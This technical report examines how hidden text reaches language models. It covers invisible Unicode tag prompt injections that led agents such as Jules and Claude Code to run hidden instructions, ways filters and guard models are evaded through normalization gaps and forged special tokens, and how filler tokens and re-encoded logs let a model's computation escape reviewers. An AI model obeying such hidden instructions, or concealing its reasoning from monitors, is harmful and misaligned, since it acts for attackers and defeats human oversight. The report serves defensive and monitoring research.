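Graves therefore uses the hinted conditions to measure whether a model can decode invisible text once someone points it out (capability), and the unhinted conditions to measure whether it notices and acts on the text by itself (spontaneous susceptibility). An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't add a hint to the system prompt, so the low unhinted rates apply. The higher hinted rates become relevant when the attacker can also influence the tool descriptions or other instructions that an agent receives.

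A spontaneous rate of a few per cent can still matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents. Graves's test also didn't include a Gemini model, and Rehberger's demonstrations with Gemini are less reassuring. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google's coding agent Jules followed hidden instructions in a task description without any explanation of the encoding. Rehberger wrote that the latest Gemini models do this "quite reliably", though not always. His demonstrations don't contradict Graves's results, because they show that the attack can work but don't measure how often. The situations also differ, since the hidden text in Graves's test competed with a clear visible question, while Jules was already looking for instructions in the text it received.

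Adding invisible characters can also weaken refusals. Gao and colleagues reported this effect for variation selectors in 2025, but the invisible characters in Maddula's tests did not weaken refusals on average.

### How vendors have responded

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, made the problem public on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. In Goodside's example, an invisible instruction in pasted text made ChatGPT create an image. Rehberger reported the same behaviour in Google's models on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. Google's models read tags poorly at the time, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, often followed such instructions. By August 2025 Google had not fixed the problem in the model or its programming interface, so every application built on Gemini inherited it.

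Rehberger also notified the other major vendors. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reported that OpenAI was apparently the only one to have dealt with tags in the model or interface. Tests by Li and colleagues and by Graves are consistent with this. ChatGPT dropped 98 of the 130 characters from pasted text and 97 from an uploaded document, and the Tags block has 97 characters in use. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tags, but it decoded zero-width characters, so a fix for one family of characters does not protect against the others.

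Some application developers acted without waiting for the model vendors. Sourcegraph, the company behind the coding agent Amp, fixed its product soon after Rehberger's June 2025 report, apparently by cleaning the input. AWS advises developers to remove tag characters before text reaches a model, although this turns a few flag emoji into plain black flags.

Google declined to act on a later report from the security company FireTail, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (8 October 2025). BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving the user. That view fits a chatbot that only summarizes text, but not an agent that runs commands. Jules followed hidden instructions to add and run code, and nobody had to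 deceive its user first. The problem continued with Gemini 3, which Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes as "exceptional" at interpreting invisible instructions.

FireTail found Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot resilient, and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable. But in early February 2026, Rehberger got hidden instructions to work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, but the claude.ai website did not. He couldn't tell whether the change was deliberate.

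Vendors still had no common solution by October 2026. That month, the email security company Sublime Security found tag characters in a real invoice fraud message and tested it on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an attack (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*).

### What human reviewers miss

A person and an assistant can receive different information from the same web page, email or calendar entry. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni describes a calendar entry from FireTail's tests that people saw as "Meeting." and Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." The tests also changed the organizer's name that Gemini reported, and the recipient did not need to accept the invitation. In the October invoice fraud, the visible email pressed a financial controller to pay about $88,000,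 while hidden text told any email agent to forward the message, apparently to the accounts department.

Criminals also use the characters in attacks that don't target language models. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that put tag characters inside words such as "funding" to get past email filters. The campaign reached 2.37 million messages per weekday but failed, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*.

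Invisible characters undermine the usual assumption that careful reading of code reveals what a program does. "Trojan Source" (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) used direction marks to make source code look different from what the computer runs. With coding agents, the hidden text can also be outside the code. When a user assigned a GitHub issue to Jules, the software copied the issue's text, including hidden characters that the Jules interface didn't show either. The agent's plan and the finished code did contain visible traces of the hidden request, so a reviewer who read the plan could have noticed the problem without seeing the hidden text. In this demonstration, however, Jules approved the plan automatically.

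Agent "skills", which are text files of instructions for doing a task, pose a similar problem because users often download ones that strangers have written. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added an invisible instruction to a skill from OpenAI's collection, and Claude Code carried it out with automatic approval of commands switched on. *When Skills Lie* (2026) studies a simpler version that hides instructions in HTML comments, which disappear when a program displays the file as a formatted page. A reviewer can find these comments by opening the raw text, but tag characters usually stay invisible there too. They also remain when someone copies or forwards the text, so a reviewer who approves the visible words can pass on an instruction without seeing it.

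A program can easily find these characters by listing the text's code points. Rehberger's scanner gives a serious warning when it finds more than ten tag characters in a row, so the emoji for England's flag, which contains six, doesn't trigger it. In February 2026 he ran the scanner on OpenAI's skills and OpenClaw's public collection. He found mostly emojis, a few test cases for other scanners, and nothing that looked malicious.

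## When the filter, the guard model and the main model read different text

A scanner can find invisible characters only if it receives the original code points. Many programs change text before using it, and the programs in one chat service often change it in different ways. The filter, the guard model and the main model may then each process a slightly different version of the same message.

### The four normalization forms

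Unicode often allows several ways to write the same text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. For example, é can be the single code point U+00E9 or the letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers characters that may look different, such as the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) and the separate letters f and i.

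The four normalization forms combine a few simple operations:

NFD(x) = order(D(x)), and NFC(x) = compose(NFD(x))

NFKD(x) = order(K(x)), and NFKC(x) = compose(NFKD(x))

Canonical decomposition (D) splits characters into their canonical parts, and compatibility decomposition (K) also replaces compatibility characters. The ordering step then puts accents in a fixed order, because a q with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot the writer typed first. The composition step rejoins letters and accents where Unicode has a single character for the combination, but it never rebuilds ligatures.

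| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| é as U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Ligature ﬁ, U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |
| Zero-width space, U+200B | U+200B | U+200B | U+200B | U+200B |

The last two rows stay the same because neither character has a decomposition. Normalization alone therefore doesn't remove homoglyphs or invisible characters, except for a few look-alikes that Unicode treats as equivalent. All four forms turn the ohm sign into the Greek letter omega, and the K forms turn the mathematical letter 𝔸 into a plain A. Unicode treats the Latin a and the Cyrillic а as different letters, so normalization keeps them distinct even though they look the same.

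Normalizing a string a second time in the same form changes nothing, and applying NFC after NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone, so no later normalization step can bring the ligature back. No form changes basic English letters, digits or punctuation, so a developer who tests a service only with ordinary English prompts will not notice that its parts normalize differently.

Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized. If one piece ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a combining accent, each piece is in NFC but the combined text is not. Chat services often join text, for example when they insert a document into a prompt or send an answer in small pieces. Programs that use different versions of Unicode can also normalize recently added characters differently, because older versions have no rules for them.

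### Comparing words by their shape

Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, quotes a definition of homoglyphs as identical or very similar shapes with different code points. To detect them, the Unicode Consortium publishes a table that assigns each confusable character a prototype, a standard character or sequence with the same shape. A program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" of a string in four steps:

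1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that software normally ignores when displaying text, including the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings x and y are confusable if skeleton(x) = skeleton(y). Right-to-left text requires first putting the characters in display order. The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its second letter is Latin or Cyrillic. A simpler check for mixed scripts within a word would catch a single Cyrillic letter in "paypal" but miss "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

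The table has about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the developer paultendo. In one of the disagreements, NFKC turns the long s (ſ) of old books into s, while the table turns it into f, the letter it resembles. A program that applies NFKC before consulting the table therefore gets a different answer from one that looks up the original character. The django-registration package, which handles website sign-ups, looks up the original, as paultendo notes in *confusable detection without nfkc*.

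### One string in four versions

A travel website's chatbot might have a keyword filter that checks each message first, a guard model that classifies it, a main model that answers it, and a log that stores it for later review. A user copies the words "ﬁne café" from a menu. In the copied text, "fi" is a single ligature and the é is two code points.

Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents all the normalization settings in the table below, and Hugging Face's *Components* describes normalization as optional. This combination of settings is hypothetical, but a service could easily end up with it if different teams or suppliers provided the parts.

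| Part | Setting | "fi" | "é" | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | No normalization | Ligature | e + accent | 9 | 12 |
| Guard model | Lower case, accents removed | Ligature | e | 8 | 10 |
| Main model | NFC | Ligature | é | 8 | 11 |
| Log | NFKC | f + i | é | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the filter looks for "fine" and "café", both typed in the usual way. It finds neither in the original message. It would find "café" if the message were first normalized with NFC, and both words with NFKC. Someone who later searches the log will find both words, but won't be able to tell from it why the filter missed them, because the log no longer contains the original characters.

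A tokenizer's vocabulary also affects what the model reads. If the guard's vocabulary has no entry for the ligature, its tokenizer may replace the ligature or the whole word with an "unknown" token, while a byte-level tokenizer in the main model encodes the ligature's three bytes. *TokSuite* notes that a vocabulary built without normalization can contain two tokens for é, one for each way of writing it. The two tokens look identical but have separate embeddings.

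The software that runs a model can also shorten its input. *Tokenizer*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for its Transformers library, describes a truncation setting that cuts text to the longest input the model accepts. If the guard accepts less text than the main model, it may classify only the beginning of a long document. Truncation is off by default, and the library can instead split the text into overlapping segments, which lets a guard check all of it.

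Di Cristofaro found similar disagreements in software that linguists use to count words. The test sentence was "No matter what, love is love!", with emojis added and look-alike characters in "love". A person would count eight items, but AntConc counted nine, and LancsBox X and Sketch Engine each counted thirteen. These programs do not use language-model tokenizers, but the example shows that ordinary tools can disagree about a short, harmless sentence.

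### Why a guard model is a second reader

A guard model has its own tokenizer, embeddings and training data, so it may misread different strings than the main model does. Guards are often smaller than the main model, and smaller models usually cope worse with unusual tokenizations, so the main model may recover a word from pieces that the guard can't put together.

Homoglyphs affect a keyword filter even more, because it compares code points and cannot infer the intended word. The language models in Maddula's tests usually interpreted requests with look-alike letters correctly, but a filter searching those requests for exact words would have missed every altered word.

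Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that slight spelling changes could make classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers miss content they had previously detected, while classifiers with Unigram tokenizers were unaffected.

This difference is limited evidence for Unigram. The study tested only nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenizers. The tokenizer was closely tied to the model family, so architecture or training could also explain part of the result. One Unigram classifier detected only 35.6% of the unaltered samples for its task, compared with about 60% for the other two. Schulz and colleagues also cite work by Chester in which other character changes misled a Unigram-based guard from Meta, so Unigram may help with one type of change without making a guard reliable in general.

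A later study, Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), tested ten guard models from six organizations on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had appeared in the training data. Two other guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the request, which a keyword filter can't do. The overall figures combine 21 types of attack, so they don't show how much of the drop came from altered characters.

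A better way to measure that is to give a guard the same messages with and without character changes. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, does this with 900 samples. Each has a clean version and a version with typing errors, altered accent marks and mistakes typical of scanned text, with 1 to 20 random changes per sentence. The set includes 200 safe samples, so it also tests whether a guard starts blocking harmless messages when people type badly. Because the errors are random, they measure everyday reliability, and a guard that handles them well could still fail on changes that someone chose deliberately.

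A guard that differs from the main model also has an advantage. If either the filter or the guard can stop a message, harmful content gets through only when both miss it. Having both helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Two guards with different tokenizers could still share a weakness if both discard the same characters or were trained on similar data.

### When text becomes structure

Special tokens create a more serious kind of disagreement, because the same characters can be either part of a message or a boundary between messages. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this problem to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database treats part of the text as a command.

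Willison's example uses the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. When a user types the marker's written form, the tokenizer can encode it in two ways:

| Treatment | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| Special token | 32001 |
| Ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The six ordinary tokens spell out the marker but have no structural role. If the software produces token 32001 instead, the model receives the same token that the chat template uses to begin an answer, even though the user wrote it. Someone who has only the decoded text can't tell which version the model received.

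Libraries have different settings for whether a marker becomes a special token or ordinary tokens. Transformers produces the special token by default, and its `split_special_tokens` setting breaks the marker into ordinary tokens instead. The change note *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint* describes a similar choice in llama.cpp, a program that runs open models. Its server's tokenization function also recognizes special tokens by default.

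OpenAI's tiktoken is more cautious. According to its source file *tiktoken / core.py*, special tokens "can be used to trick a model", so the library stops with an error when it finds one in the text. The developer then has to choose whether to encode it as a special token or as ordinary text. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the first choice turns the end-of-text marker into the single ID 50256, and the second turns it into seven ordinary tokens. The error prevents a silent mistake, but it can also interrupt a harmless conversation, for example when a programmer asks what the marker means. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, encodes such text as ordinary tokens and has a separate function for special ones.

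| Software | Default treatment of a marker in text |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Special token |
| llama.cpp tokenization function | Special token |
| tiktoken | Error |
| torchtune | Ordinary text |

Changing this setting is not enough if the software has already combined the whole conversation into one string, because the real markers and the user's copy are then identical. A tokenizer that recognizes markers converts both to special tokens, while one that doesn't breaks up the real markers along with the copy.

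The solution is to encode each message separately and add the markers as IDs:

input = [start ID] + encode(message) + [end ID]

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company moved to this design. Its first template wrote the markers as ordinary text, so users could type them too, and each one took about three tokens. Later versions insert control tokens that exist only as IDs, which no typed text can produce. Willison recommended a Transformers function that applies the chat template, but wanted confirmation that it handled user-typed markers correctly. Developers can check this by sending a marker's written form through the complete service and inspecting the resulting IDs.

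Correct encoding stops users from forging a boundary between turns, but they can still write ordinary sentences that imitate a developer's instructions, and the model may follow them.

A guard model usually has different special tokens from the main model, so a marker in one may be ordinary text in the other. Both therefore need to encode the message separately from their templates. Otherwise, text that is harmless in one can change the structure of the other's input.

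### Checking text again after a change

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where one program in a chain accepts an earlier program's output without checking it. Schwarz tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a small Phi-3 model in August and September 2025, and sorted the problems into 41 patterns. In several settings, models that were better at recovering meaning from obscured input were also more likely to act on it if there was no check at that point.

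Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a check has reclassified it. Each piece of text should carry a record of where it came from, and the system should check again before the model uses a tool or stores something in memory. Checking before storage is needed because a program may later retrieve the text without repeating the check. The models in this study are now old, and Schwarz had not yet tested the proposed defence system, Countermind. The basic recommendation doesn't depend on those models, because classifying one string as safe doesn't show that a different string is safe.

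Normalization is also a transformation, which makes a strong case for giving the guard both the raw and the normalized text. Their verdicts can be more informative together than either one alone:

| Verdict on raw text | Verdict on normalized text | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | The guard finds no problem in either version |
| Acceptable | Harmful | Unusual characters hid something from the guard |
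| Harmful | Acceptable | The guard misread the original, or normalization removed something important |
| Harmful | Harmful | The content is probably harmful in both versions |

A difference between the two strings means a second check could be useful, but it isn't suspicious by itself, as "ﬁne café" shows. Most English messages don't need a second check, because normalization leaves them unchanged. The Unicode Consortium also provides data for a quick test that usually determines whether a string is already normalized without normalizing it.

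This comparison doesn't expose characters that the normalization form leaves unchanged, such as a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space, so the guard also needs a version of the text based on skeletons or with invisible characters removed. If the guard flags one of these versions, a reviewer has to find the corresponding place in the original. The Hugging Face tokenizer library can record which original characters each token came from, although its simplest normalization function returns only the normalized text.

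### What heavy normalization damages

A service could avoid most of these mismatches by replacing every unusual character before any other program received the text, but many of these characters carry meaning. The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. It also turns ¼ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe would become 11⁄4, or almost three cups. *TokSuite* notes that a tokenizer with NFKC can't recover such characters when it decodes its tokens.

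Removing accents causes similar problems, such as making the Spanish words "papá" (dad) and "papa" (potato) identical. Invisible characters can also distinguish words. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing a zero-width joiner from the name of Sri Lanka changes its first part into a form that readers find unacceptable.

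Replacing homoglyphs would do the most damage outside English. The Russian word for litter, "сор", has the same skeleton as the English word "cop". Replacement would also corrupt some English text, since the table treats the digit 1 as a lower-case L and would turn "A1" into "Al". The Unicode Consortium therefore intends skeletons for comparison, not display, and warns that a search for words with a look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

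These examples are a reason to apply heavy normalization only to a separate copy for the filter and guard, and to give the main model text that keeps its meaning. A mistake the guard makes on the copy then won't corrupt a recipe or a Persian sentence in the main model's input. But the filter and guard will again read different text from the main model, so the service needs to keep the original and record which version each program used.

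## What a written transcript leaves out

A log can lose information even when every program in a service treats characters the same way. The model produces token IDs, but services often save only the text decoded from them, and monitors and reviewers work from that text.

### From sampled tokens to saved text

After a model generates token IDs, the software around it decodes them into a string and splits the string into parts, such as reasoning, answer and tool calls. *On-Policy Corrections*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's training software, describes how both steps can lose information.

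Decoding tokens into text discards the boundaries between them. The team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft Research's training software, gives an example in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. A model writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, but when the software later encodes the same word, it gets HAV + ING. Both versions have two tokens, so even a token count wouldn't reveal the difference.

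Special tokens usually disappear too, because vLLM leaves them out of its output text by default. Google's Gemma 4 marks the boundaries of its reasoning with special tokens, and without them the reasoning and the answer run together, so vLLM's parser for Gemma 4 turns this default off. If the token that ends a turn is missing, a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the model finished its answer or reached a length limit.

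Re-encoding the saved text can also create special tokens that the model never produced. When Dong and Qin re-encoded sampled answers, they found three in which a Llama model had spelled out a special token using ordinary tokens. The tokenizer converted each of these into the real special token. Three other answers had stopped partway through a multi-byte character. Decoding replaced the incomplete bytes with a standard error symbol, so the text no longer contained the original bytes.

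Tool calls can change even more. The software converts the model's text into a structured object, then writes the object out again for the next request, often with different spacing. According to the vLLM post, some programs also correct errors in the call, so a reviewer may see a valid command where the model wrote a faulty one. Dong and Qin converted nine sample tool calls and wrote them out again, and the text changed in all nine.

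Agents also edit their own history. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes models whose software removes earlier reasoning, and coding agents that replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when the conversation gets too long. A full transcript can then contain text the model no longer had when it took a later step. A reviewer might assume the model ignored an early warning that the summary had left out.

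Invisible characters remain in the stored text and disappear only when a program draws it on a screen.

| Record of a run | Token boundaries | Special tokens | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Decoded text with special tokens | Lost | Kept in written form | Kept |
| Decoded text with vLLM's default | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Text on a screen | Lost | Usually hidden | Usually hidden |

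### An addition model whose working disappeared

When a transcript leaves out token boundaries, a computation can look shorter than it was. A reader demonstrated this with a small model in a comment on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong. The model added numbers that were written backwards and padded with zeros, so 57 + 68 = 125 became 750 + 860 = 521. Writing the ones digit first makes addition easier because each carry then affects only later digits.

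| Step | Digits added | Carry from the previous step | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model wrote the answer as three tokens, 5, 2 and 1, and ran its whole network once for each. Its vocabulary also had single tokens for three-digit numbers. When the reader saved the text and encoded it again, the answer became the single token 521, and the sequence shrank from 13 tokens to 7. Anyone who counted steps in the re-encoded log would conclude the model had added the numbers in one step.

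The model had two layers and represented each token with only 16 numbers. The reader had chosen this size after trying several, so that the model could learn to add digit by digit but not to produce the whole answer as one token. Models about four times as wide began to manage the one-token version.

This example shows that a re-encoded log can hide steps, but the model was trained directly to work this way. The research agenda reports no evidence that language models have learned on their own to hide computation in non-canonical tokens. A model restricted to canonical output could not hide steps this way.

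However, non-canonical output is easy to obtain on a small scale. When the same reader asked several models to write "key" immediately followed by "board", they produced the two tokens "key" and "board", although "keyboard" has a token of its own. The reader also found that, without such instructions, 0% to 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, and that the share fell as models got larger.

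Preliminary experiments in *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* suggest that non-canonical tokens also make later ones more likely. On average, each non-canonical token raised the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the factor was 2.6 for the next one or two words and 1.35 after thirty to sixty words. Other random changes to the context can have similar effects, so the cause may be general uncertainty rather than anything specific to tokenization. Either way, trying to reproduce a run from saved text removes this influence, because the new run starts from canonical tokens.

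### Word replacements that changed only the tokens

*Say Anything but This* (January 2026) looked for cases where a model's output differs from its input only in the token IDs. The researchers took news articles, put brackets around a random 5% of the words, excluding very common ones, and asked models to replace only the bracketed words. They tested open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 270 million to 30 billion parameters, and sorted more than 11,000 attempts by outcome.

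| Outcome | Decoded word | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | New | New |
| Unchanged | Same | Same |
| "Phantom edit" | Same | New |

A phantom edit looks exactly like an unchanged word in the decoded text. Phantom edits occurred in every model family, and larger models did not reliably avoid them.

According to the paper, a model that makes a phantom edit "believes" it has replaced the word, because the token IDs have changed. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it recorded what the models wrote but nothing that would distinguish a mistaken belief from simple copying.

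The paper's analysis of Gemma 3 4B suggests copying. In 72.2% of this model's phantom edits, one token took the place of one other token, and the paper attributes most of these cases to pairs that differ only in a leading space. The brackets could easily cause the swap. In "on [February]", the word comes directly after a bracket, so its token has no leading space. A model that copies the word without the brackets will normally write " February", which has a different ID, so the ID changes even though the model hasn't attempted a replacement.

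Copying without the brackets is harder to apply to the 19.7% of phantom edits where the output used more tokens than the input, as when "HIV" became H + IV. Token sampling was fairly random, which could explain some of these splits.

The researchers also blocked the token IDs that had appeared in phantom edits and repeated the task. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5% of attempts, and the models replaced more words successfully. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could already do the task. But blocking the token a model would use to copy a word makes it write something else, whatever caused the copying.

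Researchers could settle the question with a control task in which the models copy the bracketed article without the brackets and without changing any words. If the IDs changed just as often, researchers would not need to assume that the models mistook a new ID for a new word.

### How far re-encoding moves a training update

Developers also use records of runs for training. In reinforcement learning, the training program raises or lowers the probability of the sampled tokens depending on the answer's score. If the program receives only text, it has to encode the text again. Hugging Face explains that it may then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled.

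Dong and Qin measured how sensitive training is to such a change. Starting each time from the same saved version of a model, they computed three updates:

- one from eight answers in their original tokens
- one from the same eight answers with some tokens split in two
- one from eight other answers to problems of the same kind

They wrote ΔW for the change that an update makes to the trained weights, and measured the distance between two updates A and B relative to their average length:

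c(A, B) = ‖ΔW_A − ΔW_B‖ / [½(‖ΔW_A‖ + ‖ΔW_B‖)]

Their main result is the ratio

R = mean c(original, split) / mean c(original, other answers),

where the means run over many batches. If splitting tokens has no effect, R is 0. If it moves the update as far as using entirely different answers does, R is 1.

Dong and Qin first tested Qwen2.5 0.5B on adding three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token in each answer, or about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. The text and the scores were exactly the same, yet the update moved more than half as far as it did with different answers. The comparison is a demanding one, because updates from different answers pointed about 72 degrees apart. R rose further when they split more tokens:

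| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

R also depended on which token was split. With one split per answer in the smallest model, R was 0.715 for the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 for the latest. Early and late tokens differ in content, so position may not be the only cause.

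Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out over many batches. To check for this, Dong and Qin computed ρ, the average dot product of the changes from two different batches, divided by the average squared length D of a change. The sum of N changes then has the squared length

‖Σ d‖² = N · D · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

When Dong and Qin split a third of the tokens, ρ was 0.145, so the common direction accounts for most of the sum after about 8 batches. When they split 3% of tokens, ρ was 0.026, and it takes about 40 batches. All of these batches started from the same version of the model, so they did not test whether the common direction stays the same as training changes the model.

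A trainer might try to correct the mismatch by giving some tokens more weight than others. The Agent Lightning team argues in the vLLM post that this can't work, and Dong and Qin prove a related result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables. Suppose the only possible texts are aa, ab, ba and bb, and the model samples ab. If each text is one token, all four share a table. An update that makes ab more probable lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, which changes the ratio of ba to bb unless the two were equally likely. If each letter is one token, the probabilities for the letter after b are in a separate table that the update doesn't change, so the ratio stays the same. Only weights of zero make the two results agree. Real networks share weights between contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but a substantial effect remained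 under all five training objectives that Dong and Qin tried on a real model.

Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than these experiments did. In Dong and Qin's audit of ordinarily sampled answers, it changed at most 0.08% of tokens, while their mildest experiment split 3%. Ordinary re-encoding also usually merges tokens, whereas the experiments split them.

The effect on a finished model is uncertain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of answers to school mathematics problems. One model in each pair received the sampled tokens, and the other received the same answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The model with the sampled tokens scored higher in 14 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8.

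Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gave a clearer result of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. It excluded pairs in which the model with the sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. They give more weight to the full set because this rule removes some of that model's worst results. In a separate check, changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect in 18 pairs.

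NVIDIA warns that a large mismatch between the tokens a model sampled and the tokens it is trained on typically crashes training. The warning also covers rewritten tool calls and edited histories, which can change much more than 0.08% of the tokens. At the rates in the audit, re-encoding alone is probably a minor problem for answers that don't use tools.

Saving the token IDs preserves the tokenization that text leaves out. vLLM can return the IDs of both the prompt and the answer, so a log can record exactly how each word was split, the special tokens, and the edited history that the model received. The addition model's log would then contain 5, 2 and 1. A log of IDs still doesn't record what the network computed to produce each token.

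### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are the clearest example of the gap between tokens and computation. They have no relevant content, such as a row of dots or a sequence of numbers, and are placed between a question and its answer. The network processes each filler token through all its layers, and later positions can use the results through attention. A model could therefore do part of the computation for its answer at these tokens, and neither the text nor the token IDs would show it.

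Early experiments suggested that ordinary models don't do this. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount that Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots in 2023 and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues taught small networks to use dots, but only with specially designed training data. Ryan Greenblatt later found benefits in newer models without special training. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require connecting three facts from 18% to 34%.

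Brauer and colleagues then tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could also look inside the network. Each problem has at least one intermediate result that an observer can name. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The steps are 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 = 243 and 243 − 79 = 164. The models had to answer without writing down these steps.

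| Problem | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact and a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon added together | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | The example above | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

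DeepSeek V3's small net gain on two facts is the difference between two larger changes. With counting tokens, 135 of the 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, while a smaller number went from right to wrong.

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all, presumably because the network can't process a question it hasn't yet received. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter problems, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

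The researchers supplied the filler in these tests, but Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, could also produce its own. Brauer and colleagues switched off its written reasoning, showed it examples with filler and instructed it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. A reviewer would notice a row of dots but couldn't learn from it how the model reached the answer.

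### Testing whether the model uses the filler

Brauer and colleagues examined attention in DeepSeek V3 to find where the extra work happens, since higher accuracy alone doesn't show this. Without filler, the share of attention that the answer-producing position directed to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, this share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The dots in turn directed attention to the question. This pattern suggests that information passes from the question through the filler to the answer, but attention alone doesn't prove that the dots hold anything useful.

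To test that, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same added number but different facts. They copied the model's cache from one problem, the donor, into the other, the target, but only at the filler dots. The cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every position in each layer, and the model uses them through attention when it processes later positions. If the cache at the dots held nothing specific to the problem, copying it would not make the donor's answer more likely.

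The donor's answer became much more likely. With 100 dots, its median rank among all possible next tokens improved from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

For the equations, the rank improved from 236th to 15th, and the model gave the donor's answer in 6.4% of cases. Usually it kept the target's own answer or gave some other wrong answer, which is plausible because the answer position can still read the question directly.

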